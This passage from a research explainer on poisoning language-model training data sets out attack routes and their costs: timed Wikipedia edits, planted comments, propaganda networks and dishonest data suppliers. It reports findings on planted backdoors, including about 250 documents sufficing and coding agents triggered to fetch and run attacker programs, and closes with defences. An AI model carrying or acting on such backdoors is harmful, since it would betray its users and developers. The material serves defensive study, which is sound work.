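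When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots, the English one started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. They could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They also found that editors took more than an hour to undo about 32% of the edits they reversed. From this, they cautiously estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot, so an attacker would need about 15 edits for each success.

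In other languages the rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often easier targets because the program copies them more predictably, and datasets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits. Edit limits and account bans would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but they might not protect a handful of articles.

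### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also post comments under ordinary articles and blog posts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimate how often such text would reach a training corpus. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl. In the stored copies, they replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 38 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. The estimate multiplies three shares:

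pages with comments × planted comments that survive extraction × pages that survive filtering

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

The last share combines three filters. Fixed rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. An attacker who posted only on English pages would avoid most of the loss from the English filter, which could raise the last share to about 14%. The planted comments did not significantly change how many pages survived, probably because the filters evaluate each page as a whole. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds didn't help them survive either.

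In experiments, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus at these rates, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages. Only 3.4% of them have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments, which a program can do. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, however, only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to search more than four times as many pages. Moderators and defences against bots would also remove some comments, and the researchers did not test the effect of either on live sites.

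They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining data. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Since filtering removes most crawled pages, the affected pages would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. But the estimate assumes that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section, so a real attack would reach far fewer.

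Rewriting web pages with a model before training protects better against backdoors than against planted opinions. In a test with one rewriting model, 65% of planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived. Triggers for harmful answers survived in 7% of documents, and strings of random characters in about 1%.

### Why advertisements fail

Advertisers can also pay to place text on thousands of sites they don't own, but that text almost never reaches a corpus. Most web advertisements load from an outside company only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. Graf and colleagues found that, of more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

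A crawler that runs the code does little better. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, 76% of the slots contained a separate embedded page, whose text the browser keeps apart from the main page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but the samples they inspected were automatic topic links from Google or stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which a crawler can copy because the site's owner publishes them as ordinary text.

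### Sites that feed crawlers corrupted text

Some site owners poison their own pages to sabotage AI developers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that started in January 2026. The project gives site owners links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow them collect a practically endless amount of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence, which they consider a threat to humanity. At the launch, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily developers could filter out the code.

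The harm would depend on how convincing the code is, since a subtle bug is harder to tell from good text than obvious junk. But a model would also see many correct programs for common tasks, so the project would need to be widely adopted to have much effect on those tasks.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit community formed in the same month had 46,000 followers by August. Participants in such groups write false claims as first-person stories, a kind of text that AI developers value. A false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies appeared in an AI search summary from DuckDuckGo. Such summaries draw on current web pages, so this isn't evidence that the posts changed a trained model.

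### Datasets and models from other suppliers

A supplier of fine-tuning data can insert manipulated text much more easily, because the supplier writes the examples and the buyer may use all of them. If a developer buys 2,000 examples from each of five suppliers and one supplier is dishonest, that supplier controls 20% of the fine-tuning set. The same 2,000 examples would be a negligible share of a pretraining corpus.

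Downloaded models carry a similar risk, since whoever trained them chose their data. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker hijack coding agents and run commands on someone else's computer. Because these agents can run programs, planted behaviour is more dangerous in them than in a chatbot, which can only give a bad answer.

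This kind of poisoning can be cheap. In July 2026, the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned a model with downloadable parameters in about an hour for less than $100.

### Propaganda networks and state media

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, several hundred websites that republish material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data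 and concludes that the network mainly aims to flood the training data of language models.

Some of the Pravda network's text has reached Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 one year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) suggests that the network's claims can also spread indirectly, through links and quotations on sites that developers trust more.

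A page in Common Crawl's archive may never reach a model. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model reproduced almost exactly a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. DFRLab could not determine from this test whether models have learned from Pravda, because most Pravda articles are newer than Llama's training data.

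A network of Chinese public-relations sites loaded text with JavaScript, as advertisements do, so Common Crawl stored those pages empty. But the sites also carried paid press releases as ordinary text, and Llama reproduced one of them almost word for word.

Openly published state media is a larger source than the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, an open family of web corpora, for pages from state-owned or state-influenced outlets, including independent public broadcasters. These made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of those pages, up from 39% in 2013. Much of the recent rise in their share came from independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers.

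The figures are much higher in languages with little web text. State media supplied 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Controlled outlets accounted for 58.5% of the Uyghur state media, or about a tenth of all the Uyghur text.

### Training data or live search

A chatbot with web search adds the pages it finds to its prompt, so a false page can change an answer as soon as the search tool returns it. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when the tool stops returning the page. But what a model learns in training usually remains until the developer trains it again.

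Asking a model the same question with search switched off can help show whether a false claim came from search results or training data. If the claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or guessed. Publication dates also help, because a model cannot have learned about a story in training if the story was published after the training data was collected.

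In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that 33% of answers repeated them. It argued that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

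Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots several times. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had not covered, which the researchers call data voids. They conclude that a lack of good sources explains the results better than deliberate manipulation does. But a propaganda network can create such a gap by inventing a story that nobody else covers, so both explanations can be true. The researchers also note that every chatbot could search the web, so the test provides little evidence about training.

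The results of later studies also depend heavily on the questions asked. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) instead tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. In a study by the think tank Demos, reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% directly refuted them.

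*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of the 2026 Latvian election, points more clearly to search. The researchers examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants. Russian-language answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of cases, and Latvian answers did so in 4.0%. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers blame how the assistants choose sources more than a coordinated campaign.

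The best evidence that manipulated text affects models through training concerns Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus matched text that the state had scripted or curated. After they trained Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 documents of such text, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This shows that such text can change a model, but concentrated extra training probably has a stronger effect than the same documents scattered through a large corpus.

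Commercial models behave in ways consistent with this effect. Waight and colleagues report that models completed 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. In 75% of comparisons, human judges also rated answers about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable in Chinese than in English. Other differences between Chinese and English text could explain part of that gap.

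### Estimating a dataset's exposure

A developer can judge how exposed a dataset is by listing its sources and asking who could have changed each one before it was copied. The developer should then work out how much of the text on the subjects that matter comes from sources an outsider could control. These sources can supply a tiny share of the whole dataset but a large share of the text on one subject. Suppose an attacker publishes 500 pages about a small company that only 500 other pages mention. In a crawl of 2 billion pages, the attacker's pages are 0.000025% of the total but half of everything about the company. In the corpus that Waight and colleagues studied, state-coordinated text made up 1.64% of all Chinese documents but as much as 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

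Outsiders can make such estimates only for open corpora. AI companies don't give researchers access to their data sources (Princeton SPIA, 2026), and there is no public count of poisoned documents in the training data of any leading closed model.

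## How much poison it takes to change a model

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents in a large training set as in a small one. In the largest test so far, 250 documents were enough at every size tested. The share of poisoned text matters more for general damage to a model, and probably for false claims that compete with many true ones.

### The older view

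Theorists used to measure poison as a share of the data. Kearns and Li proved a well-known limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), which can be illustrated with a spam filter. Suppose a firm has 1,000 labelled messages, including 100 newsletters that honest annotators marked "not spam". An attacker adds 100 more newsletters marked "spam". The training data now contains 100 newsletters with each label, and nothing in it shows which label is right. A filter that learns the wrong one will misclassify every newsletter, or 10% of the firm's mail.

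No learning method can guarantee an error rate below e if an attacker controls a share e/(1+e) of the examples. For an error rate of 10%, that share is 9.1%, or 100 poisoned messages out of 1,100. With a million honest messages, the attacker would need 100,000 poisoned ones, so the number required grows with the dataset.

Early studies of language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 9 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, the models with the most training data would be the hardest to poison.

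### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models to test this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text and ran each combination three times.

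The researchers tried to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
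|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the extra text did not protect it from the backdoor. Every model also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

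The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They took a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on text that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. The success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training. When the poisoned share was lower, the model had trained on more clean text by the time it reached a given number of poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked about equally well. Starting the poisoning a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or near the end also made no difference.

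Changing the model also took more poisoned examples in total when a single training batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. The effect should matter little in practice, because the pages an outsider plants on the web would be spread across many batches.

The experiments showed a threshold between 100 and 250 documents for only one simple behaviour, so 250 is not a universal threshold. A more complex behaviour may take many more documents. The experiments also stopped at 260 billion tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model trained on 58 times as much in pretraining alone.

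### The count in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

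They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. The k needed for a given success rate depends only weakly on n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17% in the GPT-3.5 formula and 11% in the corresponding one for Llama. These formulas are useful only for the trend. With its rounded constants, the GPT-3.5 formula gives about 32 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000, fewer than the experiments needed, and the researchers warn that other formulas could also fit the data.

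The developer's settings had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the lowest learning rate tested on GPT-3.5, but only 20 at a rate 16 times as high.

### Why clean text may not dilute a backdoor

A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does not undo the planted response. But clean text often contradicts a false claim about a familiar fact. For example, the number of pages needed to teach a model that Copenhagen is the capital of France should grow with the number of pages that name Paris. The experiments with 250 documents did not test this interpretation.

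A proof for much simpler models supports it. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, studied linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. Training chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error, multiplied by a constant C, plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose an attacker adds one example with the label 1 and a feature of strength h that no clean example has. After training, the model's prediction for that example is

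C × h² / (1 + C × h²)

With C = 1 and h = 3, the prediction is 0.9. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the result is the same with a thousand or a trillion. The model's predictions for clean inputs do not change, because none of them has the feature.

If clean examples do have the feature, the attacker needs a stronger poison. The same calculation shows how the competition works. Suppose C = 1 and k poisoned examples have the feature at strength 1 with the label 1, while s clean examples have it at the same strength with the label 0. If no other feature matters, the prediction is

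k / (1 + k + s)

With no competing clean examples (s = 0), nine poisoned examples give a prediction of 0.9. With 90 clean examples, the same nine give only 0.09, and the attacker would need 819 to restore the prediction to 0.9. The outcome therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples when no clean examples compete with them, and on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples when many do.

The proof assumes that training adds up the errors of all the examples. If training instead averages them and keeps the penalty fixed, each example counts for less as the dataset grows, and a single poisoned example must be stronger to have the same effect. Language models are also far from linear, so the proof shows only that the explanation is possible.

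### A test with familiar names

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* offers a partial test in language models. Graf and colleagues planted preferences in the training data, such as for one carmaker over another, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name to its rival. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate, larger models were trained on more poisoned tokens. Readers can therefore compare models with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but different poison rates.

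| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

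The shift in preference mostly follows the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the training data. About 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens shifted the preference by 9.5 points in the smallest model and 11.1 points in a model eleven times its size, although the poisoned share differed by a factor of ten. When the share was 0.001% for both models, the shifts were 3.0 points in the smaller model and 11.1 points in the larger one.

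This counts against a simple version of the explanation, since ordinary text often mentions these companies and should compete with the planted claims. Perhaps ordinary text seldom discusses which of the two carmakers is better for rough roads, so the planted claims had little competition. Or larger models may learn more from each poisoned passage, which would offset the greater amount of clean text. A planted claim about the capital of France would be a harder test.

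Medical misinformation competes with true statements in the training data, but a small amount can still affect a model. Alber and colleagues reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical tests. Because 0.001% of a corpus can be a large share of its text on one narrow subject, the result does not show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their proportion mattered more.

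### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a version of subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through neutral text. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A student model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

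The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which were written for users with other names or no name, and without the German instruction. After this, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it didn't. Longer training cannot explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the student answered in German at most 4% of the time.

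Clarke and colleagues explain this as an effect of contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the trigger name always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. A linear model shows why German becomes associated mostly with the task. Suppose the task is a feature of strength 3, because many details of the prompt signal it, and the name is a feature of strength 1. The smallest weights that predict 1, meaning German, are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the name, so the task contributes 0.9 to the prediction and the name 0.1. Clean examples have the task without German, which pushes the task's weight to zero and raises the name's weight to 1. When a user with that name later asks about something else, the prediction is 1 instead of 0.1.

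The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. With 500 poisoned images in its training data, a small image classifier misclassified 9.8% of new images that carried the trigger. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the trigger, the rate rose to 60.5%.

Changing a model's behavior still takes a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that gave outdated bird names. A model trained on 600 of them and 20,000 clean examples adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 77% of triggered answers. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples, the rate was 8%.

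The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned ones apart from the trigger and the trait. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor. A larger crawl would therefore not necessarily strengthen a backdoor, because most text in a web corpus is unrelated to any particular poisoned page. But the results do mean that someone who tests a suspicious fine-tuning set by itself may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

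### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Later training can weaken a backdoor before anyone uses the model. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

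Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 models, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. Similar training with up to 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, and a developer usually would not. They also did not put their 72 pretrained models through realistic post-training, so the 250-document result doesn't show what would happen in finished assistants.

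Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied how poisoned pretraining data affects a working agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents download and run a program controlled by the attacker.

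The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that a user's own request might contain. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once.

| Model size | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
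|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rates for a single attempt are lower. A 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts implies an average of at least about 8% per attempt, and 13.1% implies at least 0.4%. Measuring success over many attempts is still reasonable, because a deployed agent may encounter the same trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

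Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file path was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger appeared. Testing only the pretrained model would therefore have understated the danger.

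The same experiments show that how many poisoned documents are needed depends on the behaviour. Hu and colleagues lowered the poison rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using one run at each rate. Success fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, though the difference between the two lowest rates is probably noise. Even the lowest rate meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Success also depended on how the poisoned text was written. With the file path and a rate of 0.1%, another way of writing it gave the largest model a success rate of only 3.2%.

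### Why the effect of model size differs

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived post-training better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted preferences, which fine-tuning weakened more in larger models. Less exposure to poison cannot explain this, because at the same poison rate Graf and colleagues' largest model had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest.

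Part of the difference may come from whether the post-training data contradicts the planted response. Clean examples of typing commands rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove that response. Questions about rival products are much more like the ordinary conversations in Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning data, and larger models may learn the style of those conversations more thoroughly. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues discuss, backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while those that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. This fits the explanation, since safety training teaches refusal directly but would not normally include a strange string followed by gibberish.

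The measurements also differ. Hu and colleagues count one success in 32 attempts as enough, which can make a fairly rare behaviour look common. Graf and colleagues compare the probabilities of two answers, so their scores show any weakening of the preference. The form of the text may matter too. Graf and colleagues planted short questions with answers, and a version without conversation labels left no measurable preference in the largest model after fine-tuning.

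Nobody has yet planted a triggered action and a general preference in the same models and put them through the same post-training. That experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It should include models well above 4 billion parameters, since neither study provides much evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### General damage without a trigger

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything. For this kind of damage, the share of poisoned text seems to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a web corpus, adding either random text or passages that switch language. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had trained for the same number of tokens, and measured both on clean text. The results roughly followed

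relative increase in perplexity = C × rate^a

The constants C and a come from fitting the curve. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the damage falls by a factor of 100 when a is 2, about 32 when a is 1.5, and 10 when a is 1.

Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2, and a model with one parameter shows why. Suppose clean text has its lowest loss when the parameter is 0 and poisoned text when it is 1, and in each case the loss rises by half the squared distance from that point. With a share p of poison, training minimises

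(1 − p) × x²/2 + p × (x − 1)²/2

The minimum is at x = p, where the loss on clean text has risen by p²/2. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate, but a small move near the bottom of a smooth curve raises the loss very little. Doubling the rate therefore quadruples the increase in loss. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters as long as the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum.

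In their experiments, however, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the length of training. They attribute this to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Training for a limited time leaves the weakest patterns partly unlearned. Longer training picks up more of these patterns but also gives the poison more influence. If the unlearned part shrinks as time^(−b) and the influence of the poison grows as time^g, then at the point where the two effects balance

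a = 2b / (b + g)

With b = 1 and g = 0.5, a is 1.33. The mathematics is exact only for a simplified model. To apply it to language models, Halder and colleagues have to assume that training ends near the balance point.

Their simplified model also gives a reason why rare subjects may be more vulnerable. A pattern with few clean examples has little to outweigh even one poisoned example. For one distribution of the data, the exponent is 1 when each pattern has many clean examples and 0.5 when it has only a few, so making the poison 100 times rarer cuts the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second.

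The law may also explain why a backdoor is so hard to notice in ordinary tests. At the 0.00016% poisoning rate of the largest 250-document experiment, with both C and a equal to 1, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 10.000016. Poisoned models in the backdoor studies also performed normally. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, against 58.3% for a clean model.

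These experiments measured damage to fairly small models after a fixed amount of training. Given Mohri and colleagues' results with junk text, the law may overstate the harm that obvious junk does to a large model in a long training run.

### When a larger crawl becomes a liability

If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a developer who collects more of the web takes on more risk. For example, if an attacker has planted 1,000 pages at random among 10 billion, a developer who crawls a larger random sample of those pages will, on average, collect more of the poisoned ones.

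| Share of the web collected | Expected poisoned pages | Poison rate | Result with that many documents in the gibberish experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.00001% | Failure |
| 25% | 250 | 0.00001% | Success |
| 50% | 500 | 0.00001% | Success |

The poisoning rate is the same in every row, so under the older view the three crawls would be equally safe. If success depends on the number of planted pages, the attack fails on the smallest crawl and works on the other two, although the attacker has done no extra work. Chance would make little difference, since a 10% crawl would usually pick up between 80 and 120 of the planted pages.

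Filtering lowers these numbers. If 40% of the planted pages survive the developer's filters, the crawl of half the web is left with 200, which is in the untested range between 100 and 250. An attacker who knows about the filtering can plant more pages to compensate.

The larger crawl mainly increases the danger from behaviours that clean text never contradicts. For a well-known fact, it collects five times as many false pages as the smallest crawl, but also five times as many true ones. The expected general damage stays about the same because the poisoning rate has not changed.

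The effect of adding text also depends on its source. Adding a million library books that the attacker could not alter leaves the number of poisoned pages unchanged. Repeating the same crawl also adds no new poisoned pages, but the model trains on each one more often. If the smallest crawl contains 100 poisoned pages, four passes over it would expose the model to poisoned pages 400 times. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 100 pages repeated four times work as well as 400 different ones. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences with only 40 different passages in each experiment, repeated many times.

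## Protecting a dataset and checking the trained model

Extra clean text does little to dilute a backdoor, so a developer has to keep poisoned documents out, limit their influence during training or look for their effects afterwards. The checks that take the least work come before training. They work best against attackers who alter known files and are much less effective against planted text that reads like ordinary writing.

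### Recording where text came from

The developer should store each document's address, supplier and copying date, and keep that record through every later step. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can use the record to find all the text from that source and every model trained on it, though the record doesn't stop an attack by itself. The main drawback is the work of keeping the record intact as programs merge, cut and rewrite documents.

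In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and removing comments or filtering them separately. This looks feasible because 85% of the pages with comments use one publishing system, WordPress. The dataset would lose some useful text written by visitors, and these measures wouldn't help against an attacker who owns the page.

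### Checking files, timing and sources

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If a dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, a downloader can reject any image that someone swapped after the hashes were computed. Hashes can't be used to detect poison that was already in the dataset at that point. Checking them also rejects images that changed harmlessly, such as those a site has resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

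Random snapshot times protect against edits timed to a known schedule. If a program copies each Wikipedia article at a random moment in a 15-day period, an edit that stands for one hour has a 1 in 360 chance of entering the copy, or about 0.3%. Carlini and colleagues estimated 6.5% for well-timed edits. The developer can also compare two snapshots and hold back text that is new in the second, as Graf and colleagues propose for comments. This delays recent information, and a false edit that nobody notices will still get through.

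The developer can also limit how much any one source supplies. With a limit of 10 documents per domain, an attacker needs 25 domains to place 250 documents. CPO Magazine reports that a lapsed domain can cost as little as tens of dollars, so buying 25 adds only hundreds of dollars to the attack. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker who spreads comments over thousands of sites. It is more useful within a narrow subject, where one publisher might otherwise supply half the text. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to create a backdoor, so a supplier allowed to provide enough data to be worth paying could probably still create one.

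### Filtering out anomalies

Anomaly filters flag text that differs from normal writing, such as strange characters or unlikely word sequences. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several scanners on prompts for a model that produces both text and images. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts with triggers made of lookalike characters, and none of 100 clean prompts. The scanners caught almost no triggers made by inserting ordinary words.

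A filter that catches most poisoned documents may still leave enough for an attack. If 1,000 reach the filter and 100 are too few to teach the model the attacker's chosen behaviour, the filter has to catch at least 90% of them. If 10,000 reach it, it has to catch at least 99%. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need to find nearly all the poison. Their most effective documents were ordinary prose, and one of their triggers was a common kind of file path, so neither gave a filter much to detect.

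False alarms matter less at this stage, because the developer can discard the flagged documents. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a corpus of 3 billion documents would lose 3 million. The loss is more serious if the filter mostly flags one kind of text, such as code or a minority language.

### Rewriting the text

Developers who rewrite web pages to improve their quality also remove some poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, rewrite pages in an encyclopedic style, one paragraph at a time. About two-thirds of planted claims survived, but only 6.7% of triggers for harmful answers did. Cruder poison, such as random characters or a word-for-word repetition after a trigger, survived in about 1% of documents.

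An attacker would have to get about 3,700 documents into the rewriting step for 250 to come out with the harmful-answer trigger intact. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, so rewriting mostly broke their link to the trigger without removing them.

Rewriting requires running a model over the whole corpus, and it loses some detail. Developers commonly train on the original pages alongside the new versions, which would bring the poison back. The experiment did not test the kind of poison that Hu and colleagues used, in which an ordinary document states the planted rule as a fact. A rewriting model that preserves facts would probably preserve much of this poison too.

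### Partition voting

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and decides the output by a vote among their predictions.

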